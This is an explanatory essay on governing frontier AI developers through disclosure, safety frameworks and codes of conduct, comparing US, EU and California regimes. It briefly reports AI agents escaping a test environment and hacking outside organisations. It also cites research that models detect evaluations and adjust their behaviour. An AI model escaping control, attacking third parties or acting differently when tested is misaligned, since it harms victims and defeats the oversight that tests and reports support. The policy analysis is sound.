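# Self-regulation of frontier AI developers through published information and codes of conduct

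## What does governing by disclosure and codes of conduct mean?

Governing by disclosure and codes of conduct means that companies publish how they manage the risks of their products and agree to follow written practices, while the state issues few detailed rules. Since 2023, governments have applied this approach to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. These companies test their models for dangerous abilities, publish some of the results, and write down in advance what they will do if a test comes out badly. At first, no government penalized companies for failing to do these things. The European Union and several US states have since begun to introduce penalties, so the consequences of breaking a "commitment" now vary widely.

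### Who counts as a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software, answer questions about biology and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are well-known examples. The definition varies between texts. Seven companies made a set of promises to the US government in July 2023, and the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited them to models more powerful overall than any then released. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heavier duties only on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

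European law sets a lower computing threshold and lets the authorities designate smaller models individually, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine rulebooks by the Washington think tank CSIS. Computing power and revenue are both stand-ins for what a model can do.

### Tests, system cards and safety frameworks

A safety test, which developers usually call an evaluation, is meant to establish whether a model could help someone do serious harm or could do it unaided. Biology is the standard case. Testers may write questions with the help of biologists and compare the model's answers with those of experts. They may also run an uplift trial, which measures how much further novices get towards a dangerous goal with the model than without it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that also tests models, cites Anthropic's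 work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which included uplift trials with novices, a public biology benchmark, and tasks in which the model tried to automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen. A tester who gives a model poor instructions or too little time will underestimate what a determined user could get it to do.

Developers report their results in a system card (or model card), a document they publish with a particular model. California's requirements give a fair idea of the minimum contents. Every frontier developer must state the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and general restrictions, and provide a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their own plans. A risk counts as catastrophic only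 if a single incident could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. California also lets companies black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe and justify what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

A safety framework is a company's plan for managing the risks of its models. Unlike a system card, which describes one existing model, it sets rules for models the company may not have built yet. Most frameworks base these rules on capability thresholds. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR excerpted, a model reaches the "High" level for biology when it gives meaningful help to people with basic technical training who want to create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" when, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous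 new threat. At High, OpenAI holds back release until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. Frameworks also cover the timing of tests, internal oversight, and the protection of model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

Developers' frameworks use similar terms but differ in content. Of the twelve that METR had found by December 2025, nine set conditions for stopping a release, eight for stopping development, and seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in testing.

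Outsiders rely on these documents because they can observe little directly. A university researcher can query the released model, but the developer also has earlier versions, often without safeguards, as well as the training data, unpublished tests and logs of what the model did inside the company. For example, OpenAI concluded that versions of its deep research system without mitigations were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which a customer using the finished product could hardly have checked.

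A lawsuit against OpenAI suggests how wide the gap can be between what a developer knows and what it publishes. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents, programs that act on a computer with little human direction, escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued in November. The state's complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), alleges that OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A developer's own knowledge can also be incomplete. OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days after the event.

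### Four questions inside the word "voluntary"

Politicians and companies call many of these arrangements voluntary, which conflates four questions: whether a company may decline to join, whether it chooses the content of its own rules, whether it must follow them, and whether breaking them brings a sanction, such as a fine, an order, expulsion from a scheme or removal from the market.

Disclosure rules and codes of conduct bind companies in different ways. A company in California writes its own safety plan and faces a penalty for departing from it. A company in the European Union may refuse to sign the official code but must still satisfy the regulator in some other way. What the rules require varies much less. CSIS compared nine texts, ranging from a summit pledge to enacted statutes, and found the same four duties in all of them: keep a safety framework, assess the model's risks, reduce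 them, and publish the framework.

Most governance of this kind takes one of four forms. In a unilateral pledge, a company voluntarily publishes its own rules. In a negotiated code, companies agree on a common text with a government or with one another, and each decides whether to sign. Companies can also choose whether to sign a code backed by law, but those that don't are still bound by the underlying statute. Under a legal duty to publish, every company above a certain size must produce the required documents.

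| Arrangement | May the company decline? | Who chooses the content? | Is there a legal duty to keep the rules? | What can a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pledge (a company's own framework, where no statute applies) | Yes | The company | None specific to the pledge | Reputation; possibly a lawsuit for misleading the public |
| Negotiated code (the White House pledges of 2023 and 2026) | Yes | The signatories and the government | None specific to the code | Much the same |
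| Code backed by law (the EU code of practice) | It may refuse to sign; the legal duties remain | The code sets the requirements; the company fills in details such as risk levels | Yes, through the EU's AI Act | A fine or restricted access to the market |
| Legal duty to publish (California) | No, if it is large enough | The law lists the topics; the company writes the plan | Yes | A civil penalty |

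Unilateral pledges and negotiated codes are self-regulation because companies set the rules and police their own compliance. The European and Californian arrangements are co-regulation, in which companies help write the detailed rules and a public authority enforces the underlying duty. A document can move from one category to the other. For example, a framework that a company published in 2023 as a unilateral pledge became enforceable by the state once California's law applied to it.

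### One release under four arrangements

A hypothetical developer has annual revenue of $10 billion and a new model above California's computing threshold. In its framework, it promises to test for biological and cyberattack risks before release, publish a system card on release day, and delay release if the cyberattack test crosses a set threshold before safeguards are ready. It releases the model on 1 March even though the cyberattack test result has crossed the threshold. It publishes the system card on 22 March, and the card covers only biological risks.

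If the framework is only a unilateral pledge, nobody can fine the developer for the lost three weeks. A careful reader could compare the card with the framework and notice that the cyber test is missing, but could not compel the company to produce it. Breaking the framework's commitments risks bad press, unhappy staff and wary customers. It also carries some legal risk, because general law against misleading the public still applies. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on such law, alleging that OpenAI assured the public of strict control over its experiments while failing to comply with its own internal policies. The state is asking for court orders, the surrender of profits and, Xinhua reports, $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation.

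The developer might also sign a negotiated code, such as the accord that six companies reached with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on the model, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. None of the layers sets a date for a system card, so the delay doesn't breach them. They also don't require the company to publish its cyber result. The auditor should discover that the safeguards were not ready, and the committee should make sure the company fixes them. If the committee does nothing, the accord provides no next step. The government announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*;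 "morally binding" is Trump's phrase.

In the European Union, the developer may sign the code of practice or comply with its three chapters another way (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*; "GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI). Signing would commit it to measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. The delay in publishing the cyber results matters less here, because the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, can ask the company for them directly. The release is more serious, because the AI Act requires developers of powerful models to assess and mitigate potential risks (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*), and this developer assessed a risk but left it unmitigated. The European Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it,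 and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). For this company, 3% is $300 million.

California's law covers all three failures. The developer had to publish its report before or together with the model, so 22 March is too late. Leaving out the cyber test makes the report incomplete unless the developer can justify a redaction, and a claim to have followed the framework could count as a materially misleading statement. Releasing the model past its own threshold fails to comply with the developer's own framework. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. If a court counted three violations, the developer would pay at most $3 million.

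A different framework would have changed that result. The law requires a large developer to describe how it sets its thresholds but lets the developer choose the levels. The developer may also revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Some events fall outside the law. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack. An enforcement gap is a point at which a breach can occur without anyone defining, detecting, attributing or penalising it.

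### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- **21 July 2023:** The Biden administration announces voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the seven companies named by Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*.
- **September 2023:** AI companies begin to publish safety frameworks, by METR's dating.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies agree at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks; four more join later.
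- **June 2024:** The European Union enacts the AI Act.
- **September 2024:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes Senate Bill 1047, a more demanding frontier AI bill.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs Senate Bill 53.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act, a similar law.
- **June 2026:** A US executive order sets up a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release, CSIS reports.
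- **July 2026:** OpenAI's experimental agents attack Hugging Face.
- **2 August 2026:** The EU's power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models takes effect.
- **24 August 2026:** The AI Office sends developers its first formal requests for information.
- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House accord.
- **30 September 2026:** California serves an investigative subpoena on OpenAI.
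- **14 October 2026:** Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reveals an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations.
- **By late October 2026:** Illinois has become the third state with a frontier AI law, after California and New York, in the count of AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).
- **16 November 2026:** California sues OpenAI.

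## Why start without penalties, and why might that be a mistake?

More than three years passed between the White House commitments of July 2023 and California's lawsuit against OpenAI. For most of that time, no American law aimed at frontier AI penalized a developer for publishing a system card with little detail or ignoring its own safety framework. The case for starting without penalties has four premises: regulators know less than developers, testing methods change faster than rules, penalties discourage candor, and developers working under a code establish practices that a law can later adopt.

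Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) gathered much of the evidence on these premises in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Governor Newsom had requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed Senate Bill 1047. The group took no position on any particular bill and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It also noted that many American AI companies had themselves acknowledged the need for transparency.

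### The argument for waiting

A developer knows more about its own model than any official does. In February 2025, Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need a stronger class of safeguards. It reserved those safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training acquire and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. An official drafting a rule that January would have had little way to anticipate either step, and could easily have made the requirement too strict or too lax.

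The same advantage lets a company mislead people. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, as Bommasani and colleagues recount, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. Bommasani and colleagues don't attribute the same motives to AI companies, but they conclude that governments should draw on developers' expertise and have their claims independently checked. This supports verification but doesn't settle whether there should be penalties.

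Testing methods also change quickly, so a test named in a rule may soon measure the wrong thing. Bommasani and colleagues described the evaluation techniques of 2025 as "nascent and ad hoc". OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists that year, so a law that used expert-level performance as its warning sign would have given regulators little information about later models. Thresholds based on training computation have a similar weakness, because they miss the improvements developers had begun to make by using more computing power while a model worked on an answer. Governments often respond to such difficulties by requiring disclosure. Weil, Graham and Fung observe in *Targeting Transparency* that they increasingly compel companies to publish information when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical.

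Fast change in the science is a good reason to keep the details of tests out of a statute, but a weaker reason to do without penalties, because some duties don't depend on the state of the science. Whatever the test, a company can publish a system card by release day, say whether it ran the test, and report the result truthfully. Detailed rules can also keep up with change if somebody maintains them. California's building standards, for example, set a maximum stair height of 7.5 inches. Building codes change constantly as engineering and seismology advance, and Californians still build houses every day.

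Penalties could make companies less candid. A developer that can be fined for a bad test result has a reason to test less thoroughly, and one that can be fined for breaking its own plan has a reason to write a vaguer plan. Some of this risk already exists. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points out that the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases over unsubstantiated claims about AI, including against DoNotPay and Air AI. Making a specific public promise is therefore legally riskier than staying silent. The US executive order of June 2026 on pre-release access does not include a safe harbor, which would protect companies that come forward.

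Developers' disclosures in early 2025 give this premise some support. Besides OpenAI's warning about novices and biological threats, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, which meant a revision within months might reach the critical level. Neither company faced a frontier AI law that would have fined it for disclosing this. But developers with the same freedom disclosed little on other subjects. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models in use.

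Lawmakers can address part of the worry by fining concealment and false statements but not bad results, so that a company gains nothing by hiding a bad result. Companies would still have a reason to write vague plans, because a court will later judge them by the standards they wrote. Only a minimum standard set by someone else can offset that.

The remaining premise is that a voluntary period produces something for the law to adopt. BBB National Programs, which favors independent industry self-regulation, notes that regulators and courts often refer to voluntary standards when deciding what counts as reasonable conduct. Its example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body. Similarly, companies were already publishing safety frameworks when California made them compulsory for large developers, so legislators did not have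 to invent this type of document.

Early choices can also be hard to undo. Engineers designed the internet's first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and it compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. Bommasani and colleagues stress that although a court convicted Morris, the weaknesses remained and became harder to fix as the network grew. Safety frameworks may already have a similar weakness, because companies chose their own risk thresholds when the frameworks were voluntary, and California's law lets them continue to do so.

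### How publication could change a company's conduct

A system card that nobody reads has no effect on the company that wrote it. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen disclosure policies, fifteen in the United States and three international, to find out when published information changes behavior. They describe an "action cycle" in which someone must first notice the information, then understand it and be able to act on it. The company must then care enough about the reaction to change what it does.

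The cycle can fail at any step. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government introduced a color-coded scale of terrorist threats. People noticed when the level rose, but many didn't know what to do, and eventually individuals and organizations began to ignore it. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure worked when the facts reached people at a time and in a form that fitted decisions they were already making. If each of the cycle's four steps works 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole cycle works only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

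These findings may not fully carry over to AI, because the policies that Fung and colleagues studied were government mandates, and the state decided what companies had to reveal. A voluntary system card starts at a disadvantage, since the company itself decides what goes in it.

**Buyers.** Many people use a frontier model without knowing it, because other companies build it into their own products, so they will never look for its system card. Large customers are better placed. A government department that buys AI needs this information for its due diligence, and it can switch to another developer. But buyers are likely to press developers on reliability and privacy and leave catastrophic risk to others, because switching does little to protect them from it. A driver who avoids a car that rolls over easily protects the people inside it. A business that drops a developer because its model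 might help someone make a pathogen gets almost no protection, since the model remains available to everyone else. Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar contrast between AI and seat belts, noting that individuals can't opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole.

Professional investors can pay analysts to read technical documents, and frontier developers need enormous amounts of capital, so they should have a strong reason to respond to investors' concerns. But investors look for threats to their investment, which overlap only partly with threats to the public. Under a 1998 settlement with state attorneys general, American tobacco companies had to make payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Investors would care about a safety failure that led to payments that large, but the tobacco companies had to pay because of litigation. Investors therefore seem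 more likely to magnify a penalty than to replace one. They can also miss what a company hides. Enron concealed huge losses while subject to federal financial reporting rules, which Fung and colleagues call the country's oldest and most trusted transparency system.

A developer's own researchers can understand a system card better than almost any outsider, and they may know what it leaves out. An engineer who thinks a release is premature can point to a promise in the company's published framework instead of relying on personal judgment. The company has reason to listen if it would struggle to replace the people who object. But employees who speak up may lose their jobs, so Bommasani and colleagues list whistleblower protections among the main ways to increase transparency.

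The chain from disclosure to action has visibly worked, at least in part, with **legislators**. When Bommasani and colleagues argued that the evidence of serious risk had grown since the veto of Senate Bill 1047, they relied on the companies' system cards, including the warnings from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described above. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) suggested that the group's findings could inform lawmakers that year. At the time, it described Senate Bill 53, which the state senate had passed on 28 May, as a whistleblower bill. The version that Newsom signed in September also required safety frameworks and reports on new models. The sequence doesn't prove that the system cards changed the bill, but legislators had the information and an obvious way to use it. Because the law they passed includes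 penalties, this success for disclosure is an awkward example for anyone who hopes disclosure will make penalties unnecessary.

All of these readers depend on the test having measured something real. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that this assumption is becoming less reliable because recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior. An honest developer might then accurately report misleading test results. Rost maintains that even full access to a model's weights and training logs would not solve this problem. Rost also argues more broadly that disclosure becomes less effective as AI systems surpass their overseers. The evidence for this is one person's ratings of six governance arrangements, and Rost acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of weaker institutions.

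### Why silence should count as bad news

Economists have a more optimistic argument for voluntary disclosure. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published work on why a seller with private information might reveal it without being legally required to. The result is known as "unraveling" because sellers give up their silence one at a time.

Suppose five developers have each tested a model, and the models received safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest. Customers know that the scores run from 1 to 5 but not which developer has which. They will pay $10 million for each point they expect a model to have. Publishing a score costs nothing, and nobody can fake one.

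If all five stay silent, customers assume the average score of 3 and pay each developer $30 million. The developer with a 5 could earn $50 million by publishing, and the one with a 4 could earn $40 million, so both publish. Customers then know that the remaining developers score between 1 and 3, so they assume an average of 2, and the process continues.

| Scores of the developers still silent | What customers pay a silent developer | Who gains by publishing |
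|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | $30 million | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | $20 million | 3 |
| 1, 2 | $15 million | 2 |
| 1 | $10 million | Nobody |

Only the worst developer stays silent, so customers can infer its score. If the real market worked this way, leaving a cyberattack test out of a system card would damage a developer as much as publishing the worst possible result, and a government would hardly need to require publication.

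The argument needs several conditions that frontier AI doesn't reliably meet. Outsiders usually can't verify a score, publishing some results could help an attacker or a competitor, and readers can't always be sure that a silent developer has a result to hide. Suppose there are ten developers, and five of them have run no test but cannot prove that they haven't. Their models are of average safety, so each is worth 3 points. The other five have scores of 1 to 5, as before. If the two with the lowest scores stay silent, the silent group contains seven developers with 18 points between them, an average of about 2.6, and customers pay each of them roughly $26 million. The developer with a score of 2 would earn only $20 million by publishing, so it stays silent, and so does the one with a score of 1. The two bad results remain hidden even though customers have reasoned correctly. A rule that made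 every developer state whether it had run the test would prevent those with bad results from passing as untested, without dictating how to test.

Customers don't reason perfectly either. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory in an experiment using a simple game. A sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. The experimenters also asked the players what they believed, to distinguish mistaken beliefs from careless choices.

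Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so the unraveling stopped partway. Beliefs on both sides help explain why. How much senders withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but many were not skeptical enough about what they hadn't seen. In the five-developer example, if customers kept paying $30 million for a model whose developer stayed silent about its score, the developer with a score of 1 would collect $20 million more than its model was worth to them.

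Jin and colleagues found this lack of skepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Readers of AI system cards are in a similar position, because they rarely find out what a missing test would have shown. If California's allegations against OpenAI are right, a reader who saw only the incidents the company disclosed could not have learned to be more suspicious until the state investigated. Investors and specialist journalists may do better than the players in an experiment, since their work includes interpreting what companies leave out. For everyone else, a VoxEU column recommends that policymakers help customers understand "the sound of silence". One way to do so would be a standard list of tests, with a blank wherever a developer has reported nothing.

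### When does it pay a company to comply?

A simple inequality brings these pieces together. A company that considers only its own financial interest will keep a commitment when

c ≤ p(F + R)

where c is the cost of complying, p is the chance that outsiders discover a breach, F is the fine, and R is the cost to the company of a damaged reputation. The left side is a certain expense. The right side is the loss the company should expect if it breaks its word.

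Suppose a safeguard costs a company $50 million, mostly because it delays a release. There is no fine, so F = 0, and outsiders have an even chance of discovering a breach, so p = 0.5. The company complies if 50 ≤ 0.5 × R, which means R must be at least $100 million. Damage to its reputation is the only deterrent, and that damage must be at least twice the cost of the safeguard because a breach has only a 50% chance of being discovered.

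Whether $100 million is realistic depends on the audiences described above. It equals 1% of the hypothetical developer's $10 billion annual revenue. To lose that much, the developer would have to lose customers who account for somewhat more than 1% of revenue for a year, because serving fewer customers also reduces its costs. That could happen after a scandal that affected customers directly, but it seems much less likely after a technical breach whose risks fall on the general public.

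The chance of discovery, p, matters as much as the size of the loss. If independent checks raised p to 0.8, a reputational loss of $62.5 million would be enough. If p fell to 0.1, the loss would have to reach $500 million. A regime without fines can therefore work if someone verifies what companies publish, but it is very fragile if nobody does. Adding a fine reduces the reputational loss needed, dollar for dollar. With p back at 0.5, a $60 million fine would reduce it from $100 million to $40 million.

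The inequality leaves out some things that favor the voluntary approach. People at these companies may keep a promise because they believe in it, or because a procedure has become routine and nobody thinks to question it. Some safeguards also benefit the company by preventing failures that would annoy customers. Then c is small or negative, and the company complies without any threat. The harder cases are those where caution is expensive and a breach is hard to see, such as cutting short a test on a model that the company uses only internally.

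### Objections to a period without penalties

Under the definition Rost adopts, accountability requires that outsiders can observe what an organization does, that a competent body can make the organization justify itself, and that this body can impose consequences. Publication provides the first, and a code may provide the second. Critics of the voluntary approach argue that without consequences, a company will keep its promises only until they become costly.

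Competition could make that moment come sooner. Suppose the developer that pays $50 million for a safeguard also loses $70 million of business to a rival that releases sooner. Complying now costs it $120 million, and with an even chance of discovery, the reputational loss needed to make compliance worthwhile rises from $100 million to $240 million. The actual loss may also shrink, because customers have no better company to turn to if every developer skips the same safeguard. A cautious developer might welcome a law that bound everyone, since it would no longer lose sales to less cautious rivals.

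Bommasani and colleagues reply that disclosure can reverse this competition. When companies publish their safety measures and a third party verifies them, departures from good practice become apparent and attract scrutiny, so companies compete to look safer. The report calls this a "race to the top". This is plausible, but it depends on verification, because without it a company can compete by describing its safeguards more attractively. The race also has to include developers with no reputation for safety, which have the least to lose.

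Another objection is that AI could cause irreversible harm before the government adds penalties. Starting without penalties lets the government watch what companies do and add sanctions where promises fail. That works if the failures are small enough to learn from. Tobacco regulation shows how long learning can take even when the evidence is strong. Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, but the first American rule, a one-line warning on each pack, came in 1966, and tobacco companies reached their large settlement with the states in 1998. Bommasani and colleagues warn that powerful AI could cause severe and in some cases potentially irreversible harm, and that society has far less time to settle its rules for AI than it had for seat belts.

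The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which measures adopted on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Experts reading the same evidence have estimated that the most serious risks are anywhere from a few months to decades away. Much of the disagreement about penalties is therefore about timing, because a long trial period without them is reasonable if the risks are decades away but not if they are months away.

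Even a fine would not fully answer this objection. If a breach saves a developer $50 million and adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the public $100 billion, the expected harm is $1 billion, twenty times the saving. But a court can't collect more than the company is worth, and no payment brings back people who have died. For harms this large, the useful sanction is one imposed before the accident, such as an order to delay a release. By contrast, a company that misses the deadline for a system card can correct this the next day. A government could reasonably allow a grace period for late paperwork while insisting from the start on the power to stop a dangerous release.

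Critics also object that companies will write rules that suit themselves. Tobacco companies lobbied for the one-line warning and fought a proposal in South Dakota to put a skull and crossbones on cigarette packs. The weaker federal rule then overrode stronger efforts by the states. Fung and colleagues found that politics had limited every disclosure policy they studied, and that such policies were more likely to weaken over time than to improve. This makes sense because a handful of companies bear the burden of publishing and follow every detail of the rules, while the benefits are spread thinly over a public that mostly pays little attention to them. The policies that grew stronger had organized groups representing the people who used the information, and they benefited at least some of the companies.

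Supporters of codes can repeat their first premise, that nobody else knows enough to write the details. They can also propose separating writing the rules from judging compliance. BBB National Programs recommends that the industry contribute its expertise and an independent body assess whether companies have met their commitments. That would deal with companies that break the rules, but it would do less about rules that are too weak, and an independent assessor might give a weak code more credibility than it deserves.

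### Do voluntary codes weaken the demand for law?

The most troubling possibility for supporters of the voluntary approach is that a code might prevent the law it is supposed to prepare for. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this idea in environmental policy. They suspected that companies could use modest voluntary measures as a political strategy to head off stricter rules. Their experiments measured how voters, activists and government officials, who all create demand for environmental regulation, responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programs. Audubon, the American bird conservation organization, helped them reach the activists.

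Relatively modest programs dissuaded ordinary voters, activists and officials from seeking stricter government regulation, even though activists and officials follow these issues closely and might be expected to be harder to satisfy. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

A code needs full participation to stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones. But according to Malhotra and colleagues, full participation is also what most reduces support for legislation. A government that persuades every frontier developer to sign may therefore prevent undercutting but make legislation harder to pass.

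The public may be better off without a law if a modest voluntary program achieves most of what the law would at lower cost. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. The saving may be worth the delay when a problem develops slowly, so for AI the answer depends on how soon the serious risks arrive.

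Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) reports two studies of how people respond when companies adopt politically contested practices, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. One hypothesis was that people would conclude that the private sector was handling the problem, and the other was that the companies' action would alert people to an issue that needed regulation. The results somewhat favored the second hypothesis. Announced changes in corporate practice could increase public support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's political orientation.

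The two sets of findings may be compatible. When a company stops buying eggs from caged hens, it shows that the change is affordable, which makes a law seem less drastic. A modest program mainly signals that someone is dealing with the problem. If that explanation is right, the effect of an AI code on legislation depends heavily on its content. Legislators who see a developer delay a valuable release because of a failed test learn that such a rule is workable, but a general statement of principles gives them a reason to turn to other issues.

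None of these experiments concerned AI, and the record since 2023 can be read in more than one way. Voluntary commitments did not stop the European Union from enacting the AI Act, or California, New York and Illinois from passing frontier AI laws. But Newsom vetoed the more demanding Senate Bill 1047 while the commitments were in place, and the law he signed a year later lets companies write their own safety plans. The commitments may have delayed that law, weakened it, or supplied much of its content. Their effect can't be measured, because no comparable state dealt with the same companies without any commitments from them.

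## What have frontier developers promised, and what follows a breach?

Outside EU law, five texts contain most of what frontier developers have jointly promised or governments have invited them to do. Seven companies made commitments to the White House in July 2023. That October, the G7 governments issued a code of conduct through their Hiroshima AI Process, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, later built a reporting scheme around it. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary review of models before release. In September, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which most press reports call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. None of the five texts has a known sanction for a breach, and under several it would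 be hard to show that one had occurred.

| Text | Who signed? | What must companies publish? | Who checks? | Who may change the terms? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Seven companies; nine more by July 2024 | A report on each significant new model they release | Nobody in particular; companies choose outside testers | No process; the commitments last until similar regulation takes effect | Nothing stated |
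| G7 Hiroshima code (October 2023) and OECD reporting scheme (February 2025) | The G7 governments issued the code; companies take part by filing reports | Reports on what their systems can and can't do; answers to the OECD's questions | The OECD publishes the answers without auditing them | The G7 governments | Nothing stated |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Sixteen companies, later twenty | A safety framework, and information on how they apply it | Each company, which must explain any role for outsiders | Each company may revise its approach if it publishes its reasons | Nothing stated |
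| Executive order on pre-release review (June 2026) | President Trump; developers opt in | No known duty to publish | The federal government, if a developer submits a model | The President | A developer that stays out breaks no rule |
| Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Six companies and President Trump | Nothing | An internal team, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | No known process; the companies meet to set standards | The board committee should see that the company fixes the problem; no sanction |

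### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The White House commitments of 2023 contain eight promises, some much easier to break than others. The companies "commit to publishing reports" on every significant new model they release to the public, and anyone can look for the reports. They also promised bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who find flaws, so a company that offers none of these has broken its word. Other promises are worded more loosely. A company can arguably keep a promise to "work toward" sharing information with its rivals by attending a meeting, and it can keep a promise to "invest in" cybersecurity by hiring another engineer.

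Even the promise to publish reports gives companies a lot of discretion. It has no deadline, and companies may withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if they think disclosing them would be irresponsible. The hypothetical developer released a model on 1 March and published a system card three weeks later that left out the cyberattack test. The delay did not break the 2023 commitments, and the developer could defend the omission as responsible. If it had used the model only inside the company, it would not have owed the public a report.

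Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their 2023 commitments. The companies promised red-teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave, but they chose the experts themselves. They also intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but didn't settle who would decide when that had happened. California's law now covers some of the same issues, so a company could argue that part of its commitments has already lapsed.

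The Hiroshima code is weaker as a promise because governments wrote it and companies did not have to sign anything. It lists eleven actions, including public reporting on what a system can and can't do, and the G7 governments "call on" organizations to follow them while more detailed rules develop. Companies take part by answering an OECD questionnaire on matters such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents. A company can answer by accurately describing a poor practice. The scheme's main strength is that all participants answer the same questions, so readers can spot a thin answer by comparing it with others. But the scheme doesn't flag companies that never file a report.

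Signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, which France held in February 2025, so anyone could then check whether a company had done so. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below them. None of the other four texts contains such a clear promise to stop.

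How much the Seoul promise restrains a company depends on that company's own judgment. Each signatory picks its thresholds, with input from governments and others where it thinks this appropriate, and assesses whether its safeguards keep the remaining risk below them. The hypothetical developer released its model after the model had crossed a threshold in a cyberattack test. The release broke the promise if the developer's staff believed the remaining risk was intolerable, but not if they had persuaded themselves that the safeguards were adequate. An outsider would struggle to tell which had happened.

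Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and explain it. A developer that finds a threshold inconvenient can therefore raise it and remain in compliance. This flexibility is justified because some of the thresholds companies wrote in 2024 were bound to be wrong. But the same terms apply whether a developer is correcting a mistake or lowering a standard to get a product out.

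### The June 2026 order on pre-release review

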